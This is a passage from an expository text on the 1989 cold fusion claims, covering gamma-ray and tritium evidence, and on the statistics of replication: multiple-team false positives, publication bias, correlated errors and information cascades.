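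One exception came from Japan, where two researchers at Nagoya passed a high-voltage discharge through deuterium gas and reported bursts that peaked at 10,000 times the background. They had one counter, of a notoriously unreliable type, and could not repeat the result. Morrison thought the shock of the discharge had probably set off the counter. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the fact. Passing the same discharge through ordinary hydrogen would have tested it, but the researchers had not tried that.

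### The gamma-ray peak

Fleischmann and Pons used a neutron counter, but their first paper also showed a gamma-ray peak at 2.22 MeV, the energy of the gamma ray that hydrogen in the water bath gives off when it captures a neutron. This was potentially much better evidence than extra counts, because other people can check a peak's energy and shape.

A group at MIT put a known neutron source in water and measured the resulting gamma-ray peak for comparison. The peak Fleischmann and Pons reported was too narrow. Its width was about 2.5 per cent of its energy, but their type of detector cannot produce a peak narrower than 4 or 5 per cent. It also lacked the shoulder at 1.99 MeV that appears because some gamma rays bounce off an electron and leave the detector before giving up all their energy. The American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989) listed both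 faults and added that the neutron rate the two chemists had calculated from the peak was 40 times too high.

Fleischmann said in Los Angeles that he was well aware of the deficiencies. He and Pons then published a fuller set of readings and placed the peak at 2.496 MeV. Hydrogen capturing a neutron could not produce a gamma ray of that energy, so they now attributed the peak to an unidentified nuclear reaction. Albagli and colleagues at MIT argued that this was wrong too, because Fleischmann and Pons had misidentified a familiar background line from natural radioactivity. Correcting this moved the peak again, to about 2.8 MeV. The MIT team thought the peak came from a defect in the instrument's top channels.

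The fuller readings also included gamma-ray measurements that Fleischmann and Pons had taken over a cell that was supposedly producing heat and over a sink five metres away. The two sets of measurements showed no difference at 2.22 MeV. From this, the MIT team calculated that the cell could have emitted at most about 400 neutrons a second, a hundredth of the rate the chemists had reported from their neutron detector.

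### Tritium at Texas A&M

Heavy water contains some tritium before electrolysis begins. When the Energy Research Advisory Board wrote its report, a millilitre of commercial heavy water typically produced 120 to 180 tritium decays a minute. Electrolysis concentrates the tritium in the remaining liquid, by up to five times if 95 per cent of the water has gone. The panel thought this concentration explained most reports of extra tritium, including Fleischmann and Pons's.

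*Cold Fusion Conundrum at Texas A&M*, published in Science in June 1990, described how tritium levels in cells at John Bockris's laboratory there rose 10,000-fold overnight in late April 1989, and how tritium appeared in six cells within a week. Some samples had a trillion tritium atoms per millilitre, enough for about 100,000 decays a minute. But one cell was in front of Kevin Wolf's neutron counters when its tritium appeared, and they registered nothing. Any known reaction producing that tritium should also have released at least a few hundred thousand neutrons a second.

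The group's main evidence that the tritium had formed inside a cell came from four samples taken over 12 hours. The first was at the background level and the second slightly above it. The third, taken that evening, contained 5 trillion tritium atoms per millilitre, and the fourth, taken near midnight, contained 7.6 trillion. The group drew a smooth curve through the four points, as if the tritium had built up gradually. Jacob Bigeleisen, a tritium specialist on the government panel, said that a sudden jump would fit them equally well, as one would expect if the tritium had entered from outside.

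The tritium could have entered the cells by accident, for instance in the palladium. Wolf at first suspected this because all six cells had electrodes cut from the same piece of wire, but then tritium also turned up in a cell with a thicker electrode. Safety staff searched the old laboratory for contamination and found none. Someone could also have added tritium on purpose. The laboratory had a bottle of tritium-rich water, and nobody had locked it or the cells away. This shows only that someone had the opportunity, and Bockris and his colleagues did not believe that anyone had done it. By June 1990, Wolf thought that accidental contamination explained his own results, but he still did not think fraud could be ruled out for the other results.

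Charles Martin, another chemist at Texas A&M, tried to settle the matter by copying Bockris's cells exactly, down to the heavy water and the colour of the rubber stoppers. He ran two of them, with palladium from Bockris, in his spare bedroom, where nobody could tamper with them. According to Science, he never found tritium in any of his cells, but the government panel's report had listed one of them at about 50 times the starting tritium level.

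Bockris thought the best evidence for his tritium was that others had found it too, and in December 1989 he sent his dean a list of ten groups, two of them from Texas A&M. *Science* checked the list. Apart from the Texas A&M work, only the Bhabha centre in India had claimed comparable amounts. The other groups had either reported far less, which slight contamination could explain, or had not formally reported any. Even if those smaller results were right, they would not confirm the much larger amounts Bockris claimed.

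### Reasons for failed cells

In early April 1989, Morrison asked Fleischmann and Jones whether there was a secret to the experiment. Both laughed and said there wasn't. Proponents soon blamed failures on the wrong palladium, too short a run, too little current or some unknown impurity.

These explanations were worth considering. The surface of an electrode can change a great deal in use. One of MIT's cathodes had picked up so much carbon, silicon, platinum and other material that the team had to strip the surface for 12 minutes before its instrument detected any palladium. But unless someone can use such an explanation to predict which cells will work, it only prevents any failure from counting against the claim.

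At Caltech, the instructions seemed to change every few days, partly because Fleischmann and Pons had announced the experiment before publishing it. The group heard from outside that the liquid needed lithium, then that it had to be alkaline, and that larger electrodes worked better. A graduate student read Fleischmann's old papers on a similar cell and found that he had baked his palladium first. Each new detail, one member recalled, "made us think everything we'd done so far was wrong". On 19 April, the group heard that the palladium had to be cast in a mould. They borrowed a geologist's furnace that night, had cast palladium by morning and ran the new cells for over 300 hours each. They found nothing, and later learned that Fleischmann and Pons had not used cast palladium.

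Cells that ran for weeks or at high current also failed to produce heat, which contradicted the claim that failures came from short runs or low current. Pons had told the New York Times that a cell with a palladium wire took 10 hours to start. The Energy Research Advisory Board calculated that deuterium fills a 1-millimetre cathode in about two hours and a 1-centimetre one in about a week, although a dirty surface could slow it down. One Canadian laboratory ran a cell for 47 days and saw no heat, while several groups that did report heat had seen it within hours. Fleischmann and Pons had reported heat at currents as low as 8 milliamperes per square centimetre, but Iowa State University found none at 700 to 1,000.

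The quality of the palladium was a better explanation for the failures, since batches do differ. If it mattered, palladium that worked in one laboratory should have worked in others. It mostly didn't, and Caltech also found no effect with palladium supplied by Texas A&M. Groups that reported heat had used many kinds of palladium from many sources. To defend this explanation, someone needed to name a property they could measure beforehand, as later researchers tried to do with the amount of deuterium in the metal. Nobody could use an unknown impurity to predict which cells would work, because any failed cell might have lacked it.

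One explanation for a failure to detect fusion could be tested fairly cleanly. During May and June 1989, a team led by Michael Salamon of the University of Utah kept radiation detectors under a table in Pons's laboratory while four of his cells ran on top. In five weeks, they found no neutrons or gamma rays from fusion. Pons later said that a cell had released excess heat for two hours during a 50-hour power failure, when the detectors were off. But one detector contained sodium, which neutrons turn into a radioactive form with a half-life of 15 hours. If the cell had produced neutrons during the power failure, the detector should still have been radioactive when the power returned. Salamon's team went back through the data and found no sign of this radioactivity. They concluded that fusion of the kind that makes neutrons had supplied less than a millionth of a watt. This rules out the usual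 kind of fusion as the source of the heat Pons reported, though not the heat itself.

### Reasons for missing radiation

Theorists had to explain how nuclei could fuse at all in cold metal and why the fusion left so little behind. One suggestion was that heavier electrons might pull the nuclei closer together. Physics Today put the required mass at about five times an ordinary electron's for Jones's neutrons and about ten times for Utah's heat. These numbers came from working backwards from the claimed results, and nobody had a mechanism for making electrons that heavy. Physicists speak of heavy electrons in some metals, but the term describes how electrons move across many atoms, which would not help two nuclei come together in the space of one.

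Morrison thought most of the favourable theory papers were weak because they started from the experimental claims. He showed the few that argued from basic physics to theorists he knew, who did not support them. A paper that assumes the heat is real cannot count as evidence for it, although working backwards from a result is not always a mistake, since physicists often have to explain results that nobody predicted.

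To account for tritium without the expected neutrons, many believers concluded that cold fusion made about 100 million tritium atoms for every neutron, when known fusion makes about one. They took this ratio from the experiments it was supposed to explain. The ratio could still be tested, because fast tritium hitting the surrounding deuterium should produce at least one neutron for every 50,000 or so tritium atoms, whatever happens in the first reaction. The Bhabha centre's own figures showed about 1,000 times fewer neutrons than this. Believers would therefore also have needed to explain why the tritium left the reaction too slowly to produce these neutrons.

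Chemists at Utah proposed that the deuterium fused into helium-4 and that the metal absorbed the energy as heat. They compared this with a known process in which an excited nucleus passes its energy to one of its atom's electrons instead of giving off a gamma ray. The Energy Research Advisory Board replied that this happens mainly in heavy atoms, whose inner electrons are tightly bound, and at energies below 1 MeV. Helium holds its electrons loosely, and fusion into helium-4 releases nearly 24 MeV. If metals could suppress gamma rays in this way, engineers would also almost certainly have noticed it in nuclear reactors, where nuclei constantly capture neutrons and give off gamma rays. An MIT theorist withdrew a paper suggesting how the process might work.

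Still, the helium idea could be tested, because each watt of heat should produce about 260 billion helium atoms a second. Cheves Walling, one of the Utah chemists, at first reported about the right amount, but the helium turned out to have come from the air, which contains about five parts per million. Texas A&M sent the Livermore laboratory palladium from a cell that had supposedly produced 40 milliwatts for 100 hours, which should have made nearly four million billion helium atoms. Livermore found none in its samples, though it could have detected as few as 500 million.

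Livermore was looking for helium trapped inside the metal, but helium that formed at the surface could have bubbled away with the other gases, where it was much harder to detect. Albagli and colleagues at MIT tested the gas from their heavy-water cell and found no more helium than in the room air. By their own estimate, though, the test could have missed fusion at up to 28 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium, more than twice the 10 watts that Fleischmann and Pons had reported, so it could not rule out helium escaping with the gas. Lewis's group at Caltech examined both the gas and the metal and found no helium in either.

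## What happens when many teams test the same false claim

Even with faultless instruments, a few of the laboratories that tried cold fusion in 1989 might have reported it by luck. In many fields, researchers call a result statistically significant if luck alone would produce one like it no more than 5 per cent of the time. A team that follows this rule and tests a false claim has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing. If n teams do so independently, the chance that they all find nothing is 0.95ⁿ, so:

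chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each team independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one team gets one is 40 per cent for 10 teams, just over 50 per cent for 14 and 95 per cent for 60. On average, 60 teams will produce three false positives, and about 3 per cent of the time they will produce seven or more. This can happen without anyone being careless or copying another team. If newspapers cover the three positive results and nobody asks how many teams tried, three laboratories will seem to have confirmed a false claim.

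### How likely a reported claim is to be true

The effect a positive report should have on our beliefs depends on two quantities. The *prior odds* are the odds that the claim is true before we count the new evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem combines them:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

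Suppose a test detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time (its *power*) and has a 5 per cent false-positive rate. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16. We multiply the prior odds by 16 to get the odds that the claim is true, so it is 16 times more likely to be true than false only if the prior odds were even. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which applies the argument to research done with generative AI, attributes much of the harm from false positives to mistaking the likelihood ratio for the final odds.

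If a field has one true claim for every 100 false ones, and one team tests each claim, the true claim produces 0.8 positive results on average and the false ones produce 5. The chance that a positive result is right is then 0.8 out of 5.8, or about 14 per cent.

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis extended this calculation to several teams in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). He concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hotter" fields, where more teams are at work. Suppose ten teams test each claim, and we hear about a claim if at least one of them gets a positive result. We will almost certainly hear about the true claim, since the chance that all ten teams miss it is about one in 10 million. But we will also hear about 40 of the 100 false claims, so a claim we hear about has only a 1 in 41 chance of being true, or about 2 per cent. With 60 teams the chance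 falls to 1 per cent, roughly what it was before any testing.

If R stands for the prior odds, α for the false-positive rate and β for the chance that a team misses a real effect, then:

chance that the claim is true = R(1 − βⁿ) / [R(1 − βⁿ) + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

The top line is the share of true claims that at least one team reports. The bottom line adds the false claims that at least one team reports. Ioannidis's own example was a search through 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. At 60 per cent power, one team's positive result raises the chance that a variant matters from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If we know only that at least one of ten teams had a positive result, the formula gives 2.5 in 10,000. (The paper prints 1.5, apparently a slip.)

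### What the other teams found

In *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* (2007), the statisticians Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland objected that this calculation ignores most of the evidence. They pointed out that a single team's positive result provides the same evidence however many other teams there are. The formula gives a lower figure because it describes all ten studies together but uses only the fact that at least one was positive.

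Knowing the other nine results would change the answer greatly. At 80 per cent power, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/95, or about 0.21. One positive and nine negatives multiply the prior odds by 16 × 0.21⁹, reducing them from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8 million. So after the same positive result, the chance that the claim is true can be 14 per cent, 2 per cent or practically zero, depending on what we know about the other teams.

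In his reply, Ioannidis (2007) stood by the calculation. He argued that teams competing in secret may highlight only their positive results, but agreed that many teams sharing all their results make progress. The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Goodman and Greenland are right about a team we chose before knowing its result. But during a frenzy, we usually hear about a team because its result was positive, and then Ioannidis's figure is the better guide.

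Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated the chance that a claim is true when at least r of n teams report it. With ten teams, 80 per cent power and prior odds of 1 to 100 as before, a false claim gets three or more positive results only 1.15 per cent of the time. If we require at least three, about 1.15 of the 100 false claims pass, along with the true one. A claim that passes then has a 47 per cent chance of being true, up from 2 per cent when one positive result was enough.

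The more teams test a claim, the more positive results we should require. With 60 teams, 58 per cent of false claims would get at least three positives, and a claim with at least three would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being true. We would have to require at least eight for that chance to reach 50 per cent.

Goodman and Greenland's objection applies here too, because "at least three" includes eight or nine. At 80 per cent power, a real effect should show up for about eight teams in ten, so exactly three successes are 13 times more probable if the claim is false. But at 30 per cent power, exactly three successes are 25 times more probable if the claim is true. As with Harwell's failures, what a few successes mean depends on how often the effect is supposed to appear.

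Independent repetition provides strong evidence when every attempt has to succeed. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) analyses this case. At 80 per cent power, two positive results out of two have a likelihood ratio of 256, and three out of three have a ratio of 4,096. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the probability that the claim is true rises from 14 per cent after one positive study to 72 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three.

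Pollanen also applied the basic formula to psychology. If one tested hypothesis in ten is true and studies have 35 per cent power, about 36 per cent of positive findings should replicate, the same share as in a set of 100 replications from 2015. The match is only weak support for the formula, because nobody can observe how many tested hypotheses are true, and Pollanen acknowledges that other combinations of values fit equally well.

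These calculations assume that the false-positive rate really is 5 per cent. Ioannidis also considered bias, which he defined as the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. If this share is 10 per cent, the false-positive rate nearly triples to 14.5 per cent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 5.7. Goodman and Greenland complained that assumptions like this made Ioannidis's gloomy conclusion almost inevitable. Ioannidis answered that bias is common, and that no finding can be more than 50 per cent likely to be true unless the bias is smaller than the prior odds. For a claim with prior odds of 1 to 100, the bias would have to be below 1 per cent. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) takes the milder view that most exploratory findings can be false even when everyone follows sound practice, and that the remedy is more validation studies.

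### When most failures stay in the drawer

Selective reporting makes it harder to count the failures. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a scientific community comes to accept or reject a claim. In the model, teams test the claim one after another and publish all their positive results but only some of their negative ones. Readers know how reliable the tests are and adjust their belief correctly after each paper, except that they don't allow for the unpublished negative results. Testing stops when readers are sure enough that the claim is true or that it is false.

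In one of their examples, readers start out giving a false claim a 10 per cent chance of being true. The tests detect a real effect 60 per cent of the time and give a false positive 20 per cent of the time when there is no effect. Each published positive triples the odds that the claim is true, and each published negative halves them. Teams publish every positive result but only one negative in ten. A hundred experiments on the false claim will produce about 20 positives and 80 negatives, but readers will see 20 positives and 8 negatives. Those 28 papers multiply the odds by more than 13 million, so readers will have accepted the claim long before the last one appears. If they had seen all 100 results, they would have rejected it.

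Better tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the model, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the average new paper makes readers more confident in a false claim if teams publish less than about 9 per cent of their negative results. Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not help below that threshold, because the additional papers are just as skewed. It can even make things worse, because readers become less likely to reject the claim early after a chance run of negative results.

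Real publication rates can be close to this level. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative, and they presented another five negative trials as positive. In psychology, some journals now accept studies for publication before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) notes that 44 per cent of these papers reported positive results, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary ones. Some of this difference may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas.

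Most of the published experiments on cold fusion were negative, and most scientists rejected the claim within months, unlike in the bleakest version of the model. Nissen and colleagues found that false claims become accepted much less often if negative results get easier to publish as belief in the claim grows. Something similar happened in 1989, when the claim was so famous that failing to confirm it was news. Unreported failures probably made the early successes look more impressive than they were, but they did not stop most scientists from rejecting the claim.

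### Five reports with one error

So far we have assumed that one team's mistake doesn't affect the chance that another team will make the same one. Suppose a positive report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio of 3 is realistic for weak evidence. Goodman and Greenland calculate a ratio of 2.7 for a result that only just reaches the 5 per cent threshold. Five such independent reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 3⁵, or 243. If the prior odds are 1 to 100, they raise the chance that the claim is true from 1 to 71 per cent.

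Now suppose that the five laboratories use the same model of neutron counter in the same conditions, so that if one counter gives a false signal, they all do. Once the first laboratory has reported neutrons, the other four will report them too, whether or not the claim is true, so each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1. The five reports still have a combined likelihood ratio of only 3, and the chance that the claim is true is about 3 per cent.

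Most real cases fall between these extremes. The table below assumes that a laboratory gets a positive result 60 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. It then adds a small chance that a shared fault makes every laboratory report a positive result, whether or not the claim is true.

| Chance of a common fault | Likelihood ratio of one report | Likelihood ratio of five reports | Chance the claim is true after five reports |
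|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 243 | 71% |
| 1% | 2.9 | 8.4 | 8% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2% |

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the teams share a fault, their agreement loses most of its value as evidence. If the chance is 10 per cent, five positive reports out of five are weaker evidence than a single positive report, because they are much more likely to come from the fault than from a real effect.

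Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same reversal in an imaginary test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is right 70 per cent of the time, but 1 per cent of pots come from workshops whose clay gives the "British" result nine times in ten, wherever the workshops are. If the two origins are equally likely at the start, five British results out of five make a British origin about 95 per cent likely. After 20 out of 20, the figure falls to 62 per cent, because the pot probably came from one of those workshops. This reversal needs near-unanimous results, which cold fusion never had. Even without them, a possible common fault limits how much we can learn from more reports of the same kind.

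Shared errors can matter even when they are fairly weak. AI developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often ten such judges made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was only 0.206, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

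independent judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

At this correlation, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five. Choosing judges from different model families, or giving them different styles of instruction, did not eliminate the shared errors.

Human researchers show signs of dependence too. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) compared papers on how drugs affect genes. Pairs of papers that shared an author disagreed about the direction of an effect 1.1 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for pairs that didn't. Shared methods or reluctance to contradict one's own earlier work could explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show which papers were right, but it suggests that a second paper from the same people is weaker confirmation than one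 from different authors.

When an error is systematic, a larger study can be weaker evidence. Pollanen proves that in an observational study with a lasting bias towards a positive result, the likelihood ratio of a positive result falls towards 1 as the study grows, because a large enough study will always detect the bias. Likewise, if gas recombines unnoticed in an open cell, a longer run only measures the false heat more precisely.

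Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, argue that agreement between studies does not show whether they have confirmed a real effect or repeated an error. Their statistical model separately estimates how well studies agree with one another and how well each fits a common underlying effect. But if a fault shifts every laboratory's results by the same amount, no analysis of those results alone can reveal it.

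### Why luck is a poor explanation for cold fusion

Cold fusion had far more reported successes than a 5 per cent error rate would produce. The Energy Research Advisory Board's panel counted 16 of 42 groups reporting excess heat, when about two would be expected by chance. The probability of getting 16 or more by chance is about one in 14 billion.

If luck were the only alternative, this count would be overwhelming evidence for cold fusion. Suppose a real effect would appear in 30 per cent of attempts, roughly the rate in one Texas A&M group's cells. Each success then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 6 (30/5), and each failure multiplies them by about 0.74 (70/95). Sixteen successes and 26 failures together multiply the odds by about a billion.

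It would take only 68 unreported failures to cancel this out, and Morrison guessed that hundreds of experiments had gone unpublished. So the count alone cannot rule out a combination of chance and unreported failures.

The measurements themselves are better evidence that the results were not due to chance. Fleischmann and Pons reported a cell that seemed hot for more than 120 hours, and in Morrison's comparison only open cells produced heat. Chance errors should not produce either pattern. Even a later critic, writing for the Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL, 2012), accepted that something was producing the signals and argued that it could be a set of unusual but conventional processes.

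Systematic error fits this record better. Suppose that faults in open cells produce apparent heat in 30 per cent of attempts, and that real cold fusion would produce it equally often. Each positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and 160 of them would be no stronger evidence for cold fusion than 16. The faults could have differed between laboratories, with unnoticed recombination in one and a badly placed thermometer in another, as long as such faults were common.

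The weak point in this explanation is the 30 per cent, which is an assumption because nobody measured how often open cells give false heat. When Fleischmann and Pons published new measurements in 1993, Science asked several experts about them. According to a summary in New Energy Times' *Britz Cold Fusion News Index*, John Huizenga, who had co-chaired the panel, said all of the pair's work showed systematic error. Michael McKubre of SRI said they still had 6 per cent excess heat, compared with 3 per cent in his own work. McKubre's result supports theirs only to the extent that his equipment was free of the errors Huizenga had in mind.

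Some defenders of cold fusion recognised the danger. *Excess Heat*, a book excerpted in New Energy Times' *On the Question of Scientific Proof*, acknowledges that laboratories following the same faulty instructions may seem to confirm a result when they are only reproducing an error.

### Two calculations in favour of cold fusion

Supporters have also used Bayes' theorem. Michael Melich of the US Naval Postgraduate School presented a simplified example in 2007, while planning a cold fusion conference. His slides, *Current Thoughts on the Program*, put the chance that deuterium fuses in palladium at 97 per cent, given reports of heat without radiation and of energetic particles. The calculation leaves out error and deception, which a fuller diagram in the same slides lists as alternative explanations. It starts with a 54 per cent chance that fusion occurs, and it assumes that heat would never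 appear if there were no fusion and no way for the metal to absorb fusion energy.

If we allow a 10 per cent chance of false heat when there is no fusion, the likelihood ratio of the evidence falls from 29 to 2.9, and the final probability falls from 97 to 77 per cent. If we also start from prior odds of 1 to 100, the final probability is about 3 per cent. Melich was demonstrating a method and did not claim to have measured any of these probabilities, but almost all of the strength of the evidence in the example came from assuming that false heat was nearly impossible.

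Dennis Cravens and Dennis Letts used 167 actual papers from 1989 to 2007. In an abstract in ICCF-14's *Agenda and Abstracts* (2008), they identify four conditions for success, including at least 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom and a final current above 250 milliamperes per square centimetre. They report that every published failure missed at least one condition, and that statistical and Bayesian studies showed that excess heat was real "beyond a reasonable doubt".

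Other people can measure at least some of these conditions in advance. But Cravens and Letts found them by reviewing the papers, so the same papers cannot be used to test them independently. Some of the conditions could also make false readings of excess heat more likely. For example, a higher current raises the largest false excess that recombination can cause. A fairer test would use new cells that meet all four conditions, with closed calorimeters and matching ordinary-water controls.

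## When people copy conclusions instead of weighing evidence

In the calculations so far, every laboratory reported what its own instruments showed, even when the instruments were wrong. But in an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests, so their choices add no new information. The group can end up wrong even if everyone has a good reason to copy and nobody is lazy or afraid of standing out.

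Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out the best-known model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the model, people decide one at a time whether to accept or reject something. Each has some private evidence and can see what everyone earlier decided, but not why. One of their examples is a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who knows that another journal has rejected the paper has some reason to think worse of it. A third referee who knows of two rejections has more reason, even if the second referee was mostly following the first.

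### The first three decisions

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and each person's evidence points to the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The first person has only their own evidence, so they follow it and are right 60 per cent of the time.

The second person can work out the first person's evidence from their decision. If the second person's evidence agrees with it, the choice is easy. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin.

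| Evidence of the first two people | Chance | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36% | Both decide correctly |
| First right, second wrong | 24% | Half the time both decide correctly, otherwise they disagree |
| First wrong, second right | 24% | Half the time both decide wrongly, otherwise they disagree |
| Both wrong | 16% | Both decide wrongly |

The chance that both decide correctly is therefore 36 + 12, or 48 per cent. The chance that both decide wrongly is 16 + 12, or 28 per cent, and they disagree the other 24 per cent of the time.

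Suppose the third person has evidence against the claim but sees that the first two accepted it. The first acceptance must reflect evidence in favour. The second probably does too, although it could have come from a coin toss. Together they slightly outweigh the third person's own evidence, making the odds that the claim is true 1.14 to 1, so the third person should accept it too. The fourth person learns nothing from that decision, because the third would have accepted the claim with either kind of evidence. This puts the fourth in the same position as the third, and the same is true of each person after that, so everyone from the third person onwards accepts the claim.

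If the first two people disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third person starts afresh. Each new pair has a 76 per cent chance of starting a cascade, so after ten people the chance that none has started is below 0.1 per cent. The eventual chance of a wrong cascade is 28 out of 76, or about 37 per cent. If p is the chance that one person's evidence is right, then:

chance of a wrong cascade = (2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

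This falls to 14 per cent if each person's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time.

If each person alone would be right 60 per cent of the time, a crowd of any size ends up right about 63 per cent of the time, which is hardly better. The crowd has plenty of evidence, but most of it stays private. If 101 people shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

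The exact figures depend on how people settle ties. In a later review of the field, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) assume that undecided people follow their own evidence. Two matching decisions then reveal two matching pieces of evidence, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 37 to 31 per cent. The order in which the evidence arrives matters more. If the first two people have evidence for a claim and the next two have evidence against it, everyone accepts the claim, but everyone rejects it if the same four people decide in the opposite order.

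Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in 1992, in which people choose from a continuous range of options. Some people get a tip about which option is right, but the tip may be worthless. Only the exact answer earns a reward, so nobody gains by moving part of the way towards their own tip, and the group can settle on a wrong option. If near misses also earned one, people would usually adjust their choices a little to fit their own evidence, and others could infer that evidence from the adjustments. Similarly, readers learn far more from a laboratory that reports excess heat of 3 per cent, give or take 5, than from one that announces a confirmation.

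### Why cascades break easily

In a cascade, evidence for a claim stops accumulating after the first two matching decisions. In the 60 per cent example, those decisions put the odds that the claim is true at 1.7 to 1, and the odds are still 1.7 to 1 after a thousand people have accepted it. A news report against the claim could break the cascade even if such reports are right only 54 per cent of the time. The next person with contrary evidence would then have reason to reject the claim, and people's decisions would start to carry information again.

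Bikhchandani and colleagues thought this could explain why fads collapse suddenly. They describe a New Mexico village where 84 growers began to use a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share using it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent within two years because the villagers decided it tasted worse. This is a weak example of a cascade, though, because by 1949 the growers had eaten the corn and had much better evidence than they started with.

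Regular public evidence makes wrong cascades rarer. If private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time and no evidence becomes public, a correct cascade is under way by the thousandth person 81 per cent of the time. If an average of ten pieces of evidence, each as reliable as one person's, become public along the way, the figure rises to 98 per cent. But weak public evidence that appears before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it influences the first decisions and others can then learn less from them.

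An expert who goes first can have the same effect. If the first person's evidence is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person should defer to them, and the whole cascade then depends on one person's evidence. Most of the others would be better off if the first person's evidence were slightly less reliable than theirs, because the second person would then decide independently.

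### Do people copy as much as the model predicts?

In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory using a version of this model. In the usual form of the game, one urn holds more red balls and the other more blue. The experimenter picks an urn at random, and each player privately sees one ball drawn from it. The players then take turns guessing which urn was picked. Each player hears the earlier guesses first and earns money for a correct guess.

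*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) combined 13 experiments of this kind and found that people copied too little. When players would have done best to follow others against their own evidence, they earned 53 per cent of what they could have, slightly more than if they had chosen at random. A player who cared only about being right should follow others as soon as their own evidence is more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right.

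In a comment published under the same title, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the players' evidence from the results of the games, even though the experimenters had set it themselves and told the players. Using the true values and a set of 30,683 decisions that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's, they found that players followed others 60 per cent of the time when they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44 per cent, and earned 87 per cent of what they could have. The players still trusted their own evidence too much, typically switching only when it had about a 61 per cent chance of being wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1.

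In the example with 60 per cent evidence, the third person's odds were only 1.14 to 1, so on either estimate a typical player would have based their guess on their own ball. This would usually cost the player a little money, but it would help everyone later in the queue, because the guess would still reveal something about the ball they drew. Real groups should therefore fall into cascades later than the model predicts, with more evidence behind them.

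Incentives can change whether people copy others. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated earlier cascade experiments and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with others' reports. They observed substantial cascades. Scientists have incentives in both directions, since a laboratory may want to be on the winning side but can also become famous by proving everyone else wrong.

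### Songs, wine and wrong answers

The urn games are short and artificial, and real crowds are much larger. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts describe a website they built to study a larger crowd. On it, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, so the researchers could watch popularity develop eight times from the same starting point.

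In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among visitors who chose independently. Which songs did well also varied more between worlds than between random groups of independent visitors. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the screen. Some of this increase may be due to position, since people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list. The songs that independent visitors liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

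Salganik and colleagues noted that this was similar to an information cascade, but not the same. The visitors were choosing what they enjoyed, so there was no right answer, and a download did not commit anyone to a belief. Still, the experiment shows that we can't infer much about an option's quality from its popularity, even in a crowd of thousands. Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds could not tell how differently the others had turned out.

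In a follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular, and for most songs the false popularity became real.

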